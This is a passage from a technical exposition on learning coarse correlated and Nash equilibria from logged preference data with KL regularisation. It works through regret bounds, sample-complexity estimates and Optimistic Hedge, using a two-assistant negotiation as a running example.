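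Write $\hat R_i(\pi)$ for player i's expected estimated payoff. By following $\bar\pi$, player i earns the average of $\hat R_i(\pi^{(t)})$ over the rounds. If it commits to another policy $\pi_i'$, the others keep to their part of the mixture, so it earns the average of $\hat R_i(\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}^{(t)})$. The most it can gain by deviating is therefore

$$\max_{\pi_i'}\hat R_i(\pi_i'\times\bar\pi_{-i})-\hat R_i(\bar\pi)=\frac1T\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\hat R_i(\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}^{(t)})-\hat R_i(\pi^{(t)})\Big].$$

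The right-hand side is player i's external regret divided by T. With the KL penalty, the left-hand side is at most the right-hand side. This is because a deviating player's penalty is the same in every round and, since KL is convex, the penalty on player i's average policy is no larger than the average of its penalties over the rounds.

Ha (2026) states the same identity for the player with the largest regret in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) point out in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* that some players can have negative regret, so a bound on the players' total regret would not be enough. In the alternating example, each assistant's regret is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 per round.

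Chen and Zhang use this argument in their proof, but one displayed inequality in their appendix contains an error. Its left-hand side subtracts player i's payoff under the product of marginals, $\bar\pi_i\times\bar\pi_{-i}$, when it should subtract the player's payoff under $\bar\pi$. The inequality as printed can fail. In the alternating example without the penalty, its left-hand side is 0.45 − 0.425 = 0.025 and its right-hand side is −0.10. Their definition of the gap uses the payoff under $\bar\pi$, and substituting that payoff fixes the step without changing the theorem.

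### General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent

Chen and Zhang call their algorithm General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD). For each prompt, it runs as follows:

1. Every player starts at its reference policy, so $\pi_i^{(1)}=\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$.
2. In round t, the algorithm computes the expected payoff of each response against the other players' current policies, $Q_i^{(t)}(a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}^{(t)}}[\hat r_i(a_i,a_{-i})]$.
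3. All players update at the same time, using

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a_i)\propto \pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)^{1/t}\;\pi_i^{(t)}(a_i)^{(t-1)/t}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{t}\,Q_i^{(t)}(a_i)\Big).$$

4. After T rounds, it outputs the uniform mixture $\bar\pi$.

The update is easier to read once unrolled. Taking logarithms and multiplying by t gives

$$t\,\ln\frac{\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)}=(t-1)\,\ln\frac{\pi_i^{(t)}(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)}+\eta\,Q_i^{(t)}(a_i)+\text{constant},$$

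where the constant is the same for all responses. The left-hand side in one round becomes the first term on the right in the next, so the payoffs add up from round to round:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a_i)\propto\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\cdot\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^tQ_i^{(k)}(a_i)\Big).$$

Each player therefore uses its regularised best response to the average of all past play. This is a softened version of fictitious play, a method from 1949 in which players respond to the history of each other's choices. Daskalakis and colleagues note that when each player's choices are averaged separately, fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but can fail to in other games. GAMD aims only for a CCE, and it averages whole rounds rather than each player's choices separately.

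Other researchers had already combined low-regret play with a penalty for leaving a reference policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such algorithm, piKL-Hedge, and applied it to the board game Diplomacy, using a policy that imitates human players as the reference. The resulting policy predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and played substantially better. *The Consensus Game* (2023) uses the same family of updates to rank a language model's candidate answers. Its two players are a generator and a discriminator, both extracted from that model, and their average correlated play converges to the set of regularised CCEs.

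### Why the regret stays small

The regret proof looks at one player and treats the others' behaviour as given. Drop the player's index, and let

$$f_t(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{(t)}(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

be what the player would earn in round t with policy p, after the penalty. Let $F_t=f_1+\dots+f_t$. By the unrolled update, $\pi^{(t+1)}$ maximises $F_t$. It is the policy that would have done best over the first t rounds, one round too late to use it in round t.

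**Be the leader.** A player who could use $\pi^{(t+1)}$ already in round t would have no regret. For one round this is clear, because $\pi^{(2)}$ maximises $f_1$. If it holds for T − 1 rounds, then over those rounds the foresighted player does at least as well as someone who always uses $\pi^{(T+1)}$. In round T both use $\pi^{(T+1)}$, so the foresighted player's total is at least $F_T(\pi^{(T+1)})$, the most any fixed policy could have earned. The real player's regret is therefore at most the total cost of being one round late:

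$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[f_t(\pi^{(t+1)})-f_t(\pi^{(t)})\big].$$

Let $d_t$ be the sum of the absolute changes in the player's probabilities between rounds $t$ and $t+1$. The KL penalty makes each $f_t$ strongly concave, so moving a distance $d$ away from the maximiser of $F_t$ lowers $F_t$ by at least $td^2/(2\eta)$. Applying this bound to $F_t$ and $F_{t-1}$ and adding the two inequalities shows that each term of the sum is at least $(2t-1)d_t^2/(2\eta)$.

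**Stability.** Each term is also at most $d_t$. Proving this takes some care because the slope of the KL penalty can be unbounded. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives this as the reason the textbook analysis doesn't apply to its version of piKL, for which it also proves logarithmic regret. In GAMD, the unrolled update makes the logarithm of $\pi^{(t)}/\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ equal to η times the average past payoff, up to a constant, so the slope of $f_t$ at $\pi^{(t)}$ is the current payoff minus the average past payoff, which lies between −1 and 1.

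Together, the two bounds give $d_t\le 2\eta/(2t-1)$, so being one round late in round t costs at most $2\eta/(2t-1)$. Chen and Zhang add up these costs and divide by T to obtain

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{T}\le\frac{2\eta\,(1+\ln T)}{T}.$$

The bound holds for each player separately and doesn't depend on the number of players or responses. It grows with η, because a weaker penalty lets policies move further between rounds. Guaranteeing that no player can gain more than 0.01 in the estimated regularised game takes about 1,700 rounds with η = 1 and about 22,000 with η = 10.

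Each round can also require a lot of computation. The expected payoff of a response is a sum over every combination of the other players' responses. With three players and a thousand responses each, that sum has a million terms. Jacob and colleagues describe a way to reduce the computation, in which each player samples one response per round and the others update against it. Chen and Zhang assume exact expectations in their proof, so a sampled version would need an extra error term.

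### The negotiation round by round

Suppose both assistants insist half the time under their reference policies, η is 10 and the estimated payoffs are correct. If the opponent insists with probability q, insisting earns 0.3 − 0.5q more than conceding. The game is symmetric and both assistants start with the same probability of insisting, so their probabilities are equal in every round.

| Round | Probability of insisting | Payoff from conceding | Payoff from insisting | Average advantage of insisting so far |
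|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.381 | 0.407 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.022 |

In round 1, insisting is better by 0.05. With even references, the next probability of insisting is σ(10 × 0.05) = 0.622. Both assistants now insist too often, so conceding becomes slightly better. The average advantage of insisting over the two rounds falls to 0.019, which gives σ(0.19) = 0.548 for round 3. Later changes are small, and the probability settles near 0.56.

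Convergence here is much faster than the bound guarantees. After two rounds, each assistant could gain about 0.002 by deviating from the mixture in the regularised game. The bound on this gain for T = 2 is 17, although no payoff exceeds 1.

At the settled policy, each assistant's payoff is about 0.39. The coin flip between IC and CI is also a CCE of the same regularised game, and it gives each assistant 0.55. GAMD can't reach it from this starting point, because two assistants that randomise independently with the same probability choose different responses at most half the time, and mixing such rounds doesn't raise that limit. The regret argument guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest payoffs.

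The reference policies largely determine which equilibrium the process reaches. If assistant 1 insists 60 per cent of the time under its reference policy and assistant 2 insists 40 per cent of the time under its own, the process moves to a policy in which they insist about 95 and 11 per cent of the time and earn about 0.79 and 0.20. Even the symmetric outcome is unstable at η = 10. When one assistant insists slightly more often, the other's best response is to reduce its own rate by about 1.2 times that increase, so a small asymmetry in the reference policies or the estimated payoffs slowly grows.

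*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) notes that a CCE can even consist entirely of dominated responses, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The unrolled update gives some protection against this. If response b always earns at least Δ less than response c in the estimated game, then from the second round on, the ratio of b's probability to c's is at most $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ times what it was under the reference policy. This bound doesn't cover responses that become dominated only after the players have ruled out others. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard low-regret algorithms are prone to settle on such responses.

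### Optimistic Hedge

GAMD owes its speed to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A responses, so that no deviation costs more than $\ln A/\eta$. In the game without the penalty, a player can then gain at most

$$\frac{2\eta(1+\ln T)}{T}+\frac{\ln A}{\eta}.$$

Raising η shrinks the second term but increases the first. The best choice of η makes their sum $2\sqrt{2\ln A\,(1+\ln T)/T}$, which falls slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$.

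Hedge, the standard low-regret algorithm, has a similar rate. It multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of a step size γ times its latest payoff, then normalises. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved that Hedge's average regret can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ in general, even with two players.

Optimistic Hedge replaces the latest payoff with a forecast of the next one:

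$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a_i)\propto\pi_i^{(t)}(a_i)\,\exp\!\Big(\gamma\big[2Q_i^{(t)}(a_i)-Q_i^{(t-1)}(a_i)\big]\Big).$$

The bracket is the latest payoff plus its change since the round before. When every player changes strategy slowly, payoffs change smoothly and this forecast is accurate. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that if all m players use Optimistic Hedge with a suitably small step size, each has regret of order $m\ln A\,(\log T)^4$. The players' average joint play then approaches a CCE at a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, without KL regularisation. Earlier proofs had only bounded the regret by a multiple of $T^{1/4}$, or $T^{1/6}$ for two players.

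Nika and colleagues use Optimistic Hedge for games with H steps. They compute an approximate CCE at the last step, use its values in the payoffs of the step before, and continue backwards. Stopping after T rounds at each step adds a term of order $Hm^2/T$ to their CCE gap.

Three papers from the autumn of 2026 refined the regret bounds. Ha first reduced the bound to order $\sqrt m\,\ln A\,\log T$. In *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), Ha then proved that with a small enough fixed step size, the regret stays below a constant however long play continues, but the proof doesn't give the size of the constant. In *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) found that the constant is at most of order $A\ln A$ with two players but can be exponential in $A$ with three or more.

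Their three-player example shows how optimism can backfire. Two of the players fall into a cycle of four rounds, which makes one group of the third player's responses better than the rest, then equal, then worse, then equal again. The third player's forecast always lags behind, so the player favours the group most strongly one round after it was good and still favours it when it has turned bad. Unless the step size is exponentially small in A, a game of this kind exists in which the third player's regret grows in proportion to T, so average play never approaches a CCE. This is consistent with the logarithmic bounds, which require choosing T in advance and using a smaller step size for a larger T.

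GAMD has no such problem, since its regret bound holds whatever the other players do, as long as payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Optimistic Hedge needs all players to use the same rule, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. The constants in its proven bound are a more practical obstacle. Dagan and colleagues give an explicit version of the logarithmic bound, with a step size of at most $1/(8704\sqrt m\log T)$. For two players with two responses each, their bound on what any player can gain by deviating is still above 0.1 after a million rounds, while the textbook bound for plain Hedge is below 0.001. The logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only after more than a hundred billion rounds, though Optimistic Hedge may do much better in practice than its worst-case bound.

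Choosing among equilibria is still a problem without the penalty. If both assistants in the negotiation start from the same policy and use a small step size, Optimistic Hedge leads them to the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where each earns 0.36.

### Playing the mixture with a shared round number

To use the output of either algorithm, the models need to share one random number per prompt. A coordinator draws a round t between 1 and T, and each model then independently samples its response from its own policy for that round. With 1,024 rounds, this shared signal is ten bits long. Nika and colleagues include such a signal in their definition of a correlated policy, as a random input that comes before everything else.

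This also requires less storage. For three models with a thousand responses each, a thousand rounds require three million probabilities per prompt, compared with a billion for the full table of joint outcomes. The simulation is deterministic, so the models could instead recompute the policies when a prompt arrives, but each model would then need the estimated payoffs and reference policies of all the others. If the developers want to keep those private, the coordinator can run the simulation and send each model only its own policy.

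All models must use the same randomly drawn round number. If each draws its own, their responses become independent and the joint distribution is the product of the marginals. In the alternating example, the assistants would then draw different kinds of rounds half the time and end up in CC or II. In the worked example, the loss would be negligible because the policies hardly change after the first few rounds.

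The guarantee also assumes that a player decides whether to opt out before it learns the round number. Following the mixture of the first two rounds in the table earns each assistant 0.385 on average, and always insisting would earn 0.395. An assistant that saw the round number first could earn about 0.401 by insisting in round 1 and conceding in round 2. Low external regret limits what a player can gain with one fixed policy, but not what it can gain by choosing a different response for each round.

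## How statistical and optimisation error combine

A policy computed from estimated payoffs can fall short of equilibrium for two reasons. The computation may have stopped too early, or the estimated game may differ from the true one. Chen and Zhang separate the two with an identity that holds for every joint policy π. Let $V_i^\dagger$ be the most player i can obtain by committing to another policy while the others follow π, and let $V_i$ be what it obtains by following π itself. Hats mark the same quantities computed from estimated payoffs. Then

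$$V_i^\dagger - V_i = \big(\hat V_i^\dagger - \hat V_i\big) + \big(V_i^\dagger - \hat V_i^\dagger\big) + \big(\hat V_i - V_i\big).$$

The left-hand side is player i's term in the exploitability gap. The first bracket on the right is what the player could gain by deviating in the estimated game, and it shrinks with more rounds of computation. The second and third brackets are the errors in the value of the best deviation and in the value of following π, and only better estimates shrink them.

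Suppose the learner in the negotiation estimates II at 0.3 for each assistant instead of 0, gets every other payoff right and uses no KL penalty. Insisting then looks better for each assistant whatever the other does, so the computation returns II. Neither assistant can gain by deviating in the estimated game, so the first bracket is 0. Against an opponent that insists, the best available payoff is really 0.2, from conceding, but the learner puts it at 0.3, from insisting. The second bracket is therefore −0.1. The third is 0.3, because the learner values II at 0.3 and it is worth 0. Each assistant's true gain from deviating is

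$$0 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2.$$

Running the computation for longer would not reduce this figure at all.

### The bound for a CCE

Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that GAMD, Chen and Zhang's iterative algorithm, outputs after T rounds. They assume that the log covers one-player deviations from the reference policies and that the candidate reward functions include the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised CCE gap then satisfies

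$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi) \le \tilde O\Big(\frac{m\eta\log T}{T}\Big) + \tilde O\left(m\sqrt{\frac{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{n}}\right) + \tilde O\Big(\frac1n\Big).$$

The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | number of players |
| n | number of records in the log |
| T | number of rounds of simulated play |
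| η | regularisation parameter, where larger means a weaker pull towards the reference policies |
| $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ | coverage constant for one-player deviations from the reference policies |
| $\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert$ | number of candidate reward functions for each player |
| δ | probability that the guarantee fails |

The first term is the optimisation error, and the other two make up the statistical error. Chen and Zhang write the last term as 1/n, but their proof shows that it also contains $m\eta e^{\eta m}C_{\mathrm{uni}}\log|\mathcal Q|$.

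The proof handles the three brackets separately. By the regret bound for GAMD, the first is at most $2\eta(1+\ln T)/T$ for each player. In the third, the same policy appears in both values, so its KL penalty cancels and the bracket equals $\mathbb E_{\bar\pi}[Z_i]$, where $Z_i = \hat r_i - r_i$ is the estimation error, as before.

The second bracket uses the earlier formula for the value of a regularised best response. With $u_i(a_i)$ again the expected payoff of response $a_i$ against the others, it is

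$$V_i^\dagger = \frac1\eta\ln\sum_{a_i}\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)\,e^{\eta u_i(a_i)}.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $u_i(a_i)$ is the probability of $a_i$ under the best response. Correcting a small error in the payoffs therefore changes the value by roughly the average error under the best response. Let $\pi_i^\dagger$ be player i's best response in the estimated game. Allowing for curvature gives

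$$V_i^\dagger - \hat V_i^\dagger \le -\,\mathbb E_{\pi_i^\dagger\times\bar\pi_{-i}}[Z_i] + \frac\eta2\max_{a_i}\Big(\mathbb E_{\bar\pi_{-i}}[Z_i]\Big)^2.$$

Adding the second and third brackets leaves a difference between two averages of the same error, plus a squared term. One average is over the outcomes that $\bar\pi$ produces, and the other is over the outcomes that follow a deviation. Chen and Zhang bound each average separately by its root mean square. GAMD's policies stay within a factor $e^{\eta m}$ of the references, and coverage contributes another factor $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$, so each mean square is at most $e^{\eta m}C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ times the mean squared error on the logged data. Regression makes this mean squared error shrink as $1/n$, so its square root gives the term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The squared term in the last display gives the term of order $1/n$.

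In *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) use a stricter gap that gives each player an explicit option not to deviate, which rules out the cancellation between players described earlier. The theorem also covers this gap.

### How many records and how many rounds

Write $L = \log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)$. If the hidden constant in the square-root term is 1, a statistical error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ requires

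$$n \ge \frac{m^2\,e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,L}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2}.$$

The regret proof supplies an explicit constant for the optimisation error, so an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ requires

$$\frac{T}{1+\ln T} \ge \frac{2m\eta}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}}.$$

Take $C_{\mathrm{uni}} = 2$, the value for two responses per player, even reference policies and a log sampled from them. Let η = 1, $|\mathcal Q|$ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, so that L is about 12.2. For two players, a statistical error of 0.1 requires

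$$n \approx \frac{2^2\times 7.39\times 2\times 12.2}{0.1^2} \approx 72{,}000$$

records. For ten players it requires about 5.4 billion. Of that 75,000-fold increase, a factor of 25 comes from $m^2$, because the target of 0.1 is a total that more players now share. The remaining factor of about 3,000 comes from $e^{\eta m}$.

The regularisation parameter matters just as much:

| η | Records for two players | Records for ten players |
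|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 660,000 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 5.4 billion |
| 5 | 220 million | about 10²⁷ |

The number of candidate reward functions matters far less, because the number of records needed grows only with its logarithm. Going from 10,000 candidates to 10¹⁰⁰ multiplies the records needed by about 19.

Realistic constants would make all these figures larger. The proof bounds two averages, which puts a factor of 2 in front of the square root and so multiplies the number of records by 4. The regression bound also has a constant. For the same kind of regression, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidence radius that corresponds to a constant of about 43. With both factors included, the 72,000 records become about 13 million. Using preference labels instead of noisy ratings could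 increase the number by a further factor of up to 26, not counting the constant in the likelihood bound. However, the weaker coverage condition derived earlier would replace $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ with 1 and halve the number of records required.

Optimisation error is easier to reduce than statistical error. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 260 rounds for two players and about 1,700 for ten. For a total gap of 0.1 with two players, splitting the error evenly between the two sources requires about 290,000 records and 590 rounds. Running 10,000 rounds instead cuts the optimisation error to 0.004, so 78,000 records are enough. A developer who pays for human labels should therefore run the simulation until the optimisation error is negligible.

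Chen and Zhang recommend $T \ge \sqrt n$. The optimisation error then shrinks at least as fast as $\log n/\sqrt n$, which matches the statistical rate up to the logarithm. For 72,000 records the rule gives about 270 rounds, which happens to be close, for these values, to the 260 that the direct calculation gives for an error of 0.1. With ten players and 5.4 billion records it gives about 73,000 rounds, over 40 times as many as an error of 0.1 requires, because the rule omits the large factor $e^{\eta m}$ in the statistical error.

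### Why a Nash equilibrium has a faster rate

Chen and Zhang's other algorithm, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), fits the payoffs in the same way. It then relies on an oracle to find an exact regularised Nash equilibrium $\hat\pi$ of the estimated game. With probability at least 1 − δ, its Nash gap is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{m\,\eta\,e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

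The first bracket in the decomposition is now zero. The other two again produce a difference between two averages of the estimation error, but here the averages are identical. In a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, player i's own policy $\hat\pi_i$ is its best response $\pi_i^\dagger$. Since the players also randomise independently, $\pi_i^\dagger\times\hat\pi_{-i}$ is the same distribution as $\hat\pi$. Hence

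$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[Z_i] - \mathbb E_{\pi_i^\dagger\times\hat\pi_{-i}}[Z_i] = 0,$$

and only the squared term remains.

A player that misjudges its payoffs slightly ends up slightly away from its true best response. Its regularised payoff is almost flat there, so it loses very little. In the negotiation with even reference policies and η = 1, suppose the learner again estimates II at 0.3 instead of 0. Both assistants insist 54.7 per cent of the time in the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game, and each could gain about 0.0034 by deviating in the true regularised game. If the estimate is 0.1, the error is a third as large and the gain falls to about 0.00034, roughly a tenth of what it was.

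With hidden constants again set to 1, reaching a Nash gap of 0.1 with two players takes about 3,600 records, compared with 72,000 under the CCE bound. For a gap of 0.01, the figures are 36,000 and 7.2 million.

One-player results suggest that 1/n is the best rate available for a regularised objective. A one-player problem is a game in which the other players have no effect on the reward, so a lower bound for one player also applies to games. Zhao and colleagues prove that reaching a gap of ε requires on the order of η/ε records, multiplied by a coverage constant and the logarithm of the size of the reward class. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches the 1/n rate from preference labels, both under the Bradley–Terry model and for general preferences. It needs no confidence bounds and, like GANE, relies on the fact that KL regularisation keeps every candidate optimal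 policy within a bounded ratio of the reference.

### Does correlation force the slower rate?

Chen and Zhang's Nash theorem implies that a learner with unlimited computation can find some approximate CCE at the fast rate, with an error of order $1/n$. GANE's output achieves this because every regularised Nash equilibrium is also a regularised CCE, and the two gaps agree for product policies. This rules out a $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound for the problem as a whole. Chen and Zhang call the mismatch between the two averages a "fundamental structural barrier" and describe $1/\sqrt n$ as the minimax rate, meaning the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case, but they do not prove a lower bound.

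Correlation causes a real loss if the learner accepts an arbitrary CCE of the estimated game, as a small example constructed here shows. Each of two players again chooses C or I, with even reference policies. Both receive 0.5 when their responses match and 0.5 − z when they differ, for a small z > 0. The learner estimates every payoff at 0.5. In the estimated game, a coin flip between IC and CI is an exact regularised CCE for any η, because no deviation can raise a payoff and the coin flip incurs no penalty. In the true game, a player that follows the coin earns 0.5 − z. A player that opts out faces an opponent that picks each response half the time, so it earns 0.5 − z/2. Its gain is z/2, which is proportional to the error rather than its square. Since the learner cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ from n records, some CCEs of the estimated game have true gaps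 of that order.

If the players instead randomise evenly and independently, neither can gain by deviating in the true game. GAMD would return this policy here, because it starts at the references and every response looks equally good. The example therefore shows that the choice of CCE matters, but it does not establish a lower bound for GAMD.

The efficient algorithms for zero-sum and α-potential games described earlier also reach the fast rate, and both return a product policy from a single round. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues use the last round of self-play, while Chen and Zhang, for α-potential games, pick a round at random. Each player's policy in that round is not an exact best response, so the two averages do not cancel completely. But the distance to the best response is proportional to the size of the next update, and the updates become small on average as play continues.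 The mismatch is therefore an optimisation error of order $m\sqrt m/\sqrt T$, which more computation reduces. Their rule for keeping the 1/n rate is $T \ge n^2$, or about 13 million rounds for 3,600 records.

Strong regularisation gives another such case, and it covers general-sum games. The following argument is a new derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose all players repeatedly switch to their regularised best responses in the estimated game. Compare two starting points at which no player's policy differs by more than d, measured by adding up the absolute differences in its probabilities. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the expected payoff of any response differs by at most (m − 1)d/2 between them. The logarithms of the best-response weights then differ by at most η(m − 1)d/2, and so do the resulting policies. One round of best responses therefore multiplies the distance by at most

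$$\kappa = \frac{\eta(m-1)}{2}.$$

If κ is below 1, the estimated game has a single regularised Nash equilibrium, and repeated best responses converge to it geometrically. With two players and η = 1, κ is one half. Stopping after ten rounds then adds less than 0.00001 to the gap, and GANE can achieve its fast rate without an oracle. GAMD's policies also converge to this equilibrium when κ is below 1, so the correlation in their average comes mainly from the early rounds.

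For ten players, the condition requires η to be below about 0.22. The factor $e^{\eta m}$ is then at most about 9, so strong regularisation also keeps this exponential factor small, but it keeps policies very close to their references.

Such a shortcut is unlikely to work for every η. A weak penalty changes payoffs only slightly, so a solver that was fast for every η would also find approximate Nash equilibria of the original game quickly, and finding those is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks with the size of the game. A fast rate for a CCE is therefore hard to get at least partly for computational reasons, because the product policies that achieve it are hard to find in general.

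### Returning to the game without the penalty

All these bounds concern the regularised gap. To convert them, recall that always giving a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of ln(1/p)/η. If player i can gain at most $G_i$ in the regularised game, its gain in actual reward from such a deviation is therefore at most

$$G_i + \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\eta}.$$

Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive probability that any reference policy gives a response. For deviations to responses the reference policies sometimes give, the unregularised gap after many rounds is then at most roughly

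$$m\sqrt{\frac{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,L}{n}} + \frac{m\ln(1/p_{\min})}{\eta}.$$

Raising η reduces the second term, the regularisation bias, but increases the first exponentially. For the first term to vanish, $e^{\eta m}$ must grow more slowly than n, which keeps η below about $(\ln n)/m$. The bias is then at least about

$$\frac{m^2\ln(1/p_{\min})}{\ln n}.$$

The combined bound therefore shrinks only like 1/log n. Halving it eventually requires squaring the number of records. In the negotiation with even reference policies, the best choice of η gives the following values, with the earlier constants and without the smaller terms:

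| Records | Bound on the unregularised gap |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.66 |
| 10¹² | 0.20 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.07 |

This slow rate comes from the bound, not from the problem itself. The negotiation has four outcomes. If the rating noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 12,000 ratings, 3,000 for each outcome, would be enough to estimate all eight payoffs to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Any exact CCE of the estimated table would then have an unregularised gap of at most 0.2. Guaranteeing the same gap through the bound above, with 0.1 from each term, takes about 10¹⁶ records.

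Much of the difference comes from the factor $e^{\eta m}$, which limits how far policies can move from their references. Because no probability can exceed 1, a policy also can't make a response more than $1/p_{\min}$ times as likely as the reference does. The smaller of $e^{\eta m}$ and $p_{\min}^{-m}$ can therefore replace $e^{\eta m}$ in the bound. With two players and references that give two responses equal probability, $p_{\min}^{-m}$ is 4, and 10¹⁶ falls to about 39,000. For a fixed set of responses, choosing $\eta = \sqrt n$ and $T = n$ then makes every term of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Zhang do not state this corrected rate, which is also derived here from their proof.

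The improvement disappears for long texts. If a reference model gives some responses with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the second limit for two players is 10²⁰⁰. For any dataset of realistic size, $e^{\eta m}$ is then the smaller factor, and the bound behaves like 1/log n.

For one player, the exact behaviour is known. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study a learner with S prompts and A responses. Their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of each response's reward and then computes the regularised best response. Let C be the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Up to logarithms, the regularised gap is of order

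$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta\,SAC}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\},$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Strong regularisation gives the 1/n rate. As the penalty weakens, the error stops growing with η and levels off at the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

There is no separate factor $e^\eta$ here. C can be as large as $e^\eta$, but only if the optimal policy moves that far from the reference, and it never exceeds $1/p_{\min}$. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra exponential factor in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* to the lack of pessimism. Chen and Zhang's $e^{\eta m}$ arises in the same way, from bounding the error over every policy the penalty allows. It is an open question whether pessimism could remove this factor from an efficient algorithm for general-sum games, because the one-player proof does not cover deviations by other players.

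### Comparison with pessimistic methods

Chen and Zhang compare their rates with those of two earlier methods that use pessimism. The table also includes the two more specialised results from 2026.

| Method | Target | Error from n records | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du | Nash, no penalty | $1/\sqrt n$ | search through all candidate policies |
| Zhang, Bai and Jiang | Nash or CCE, no penalty | $1/\sqrt n$ | optimisation oracle |
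| Chen and Zhang, GANE | Nash, KL penalty | 1/n | exact equilibrium oracle |
| Chen and Zhang, GAMD | CCE, KL penalty | $1/\sqrt n$ | T rounds, adding $(\log T)/T$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, self-play | Nash in zero-sum games, KL penalty | 1/n | T rounds, adding $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Chen and Zhang, α-potential games | Nash, KL penalty | 1/n, plus a bias of mα | T rounds, adding $1/\sqrt T$ |

The first two rows measure a different gap from the rest. Zhao and colleagues note that without the penalty, even a single player needs on the order of 1/ε² records for an error of ε, which is the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The two older methods therefore have the best possible dependence on n for their target. GANE's faster rate applies to an easier target, and converting it back to the original game adds the regularisation bias.

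Pessimism does not rule out the fast rate either. *Beyond Pessimism* attributes the slower rate that Ye and colleagues obtained for zero-sum games to their proof method. The proof splits a player's loss into five differences, four of which are never positive. The fifth is the error of the pessimistic payoff estimate, which enters linearly rather than squared. For one player, Zhao and colleagues kept pessimism but used the curvature of the KL penalty in their analysis. They obtained a 1/n rate while requiring the data to cover only the optimal policy.

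Chen and Zhang's comparison lists GANE and GAMD in a single row, with rates of 1/n for Nash, $1/\sqrt n$ for CCE and 1/T for optimisation, but the 1/T rate applies only to GAMD. GANE needs an oracle, as the older methods do, and its oracle has to solve a PPAD-hard problem outside special cases such as strong regularisation. GAMD replaces the oracle with simple updates and has the same dependence on n as the method of Zhang, Bai and Jiang, but its guarantee is for the regularised game and includes the factor $e^{\eta m}$.

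## When some of the labels are corrupted

Every bound so far assumes an uncorrupted log. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who reads the whole log, then chooses up to a share ε of its records and changes their labels, trajectories or both. The games have H steps, with rewards and transitions that are linear in d known features. The paper covers the whole process of learning a CCE from preference labels.

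### What one per cent of the records can do

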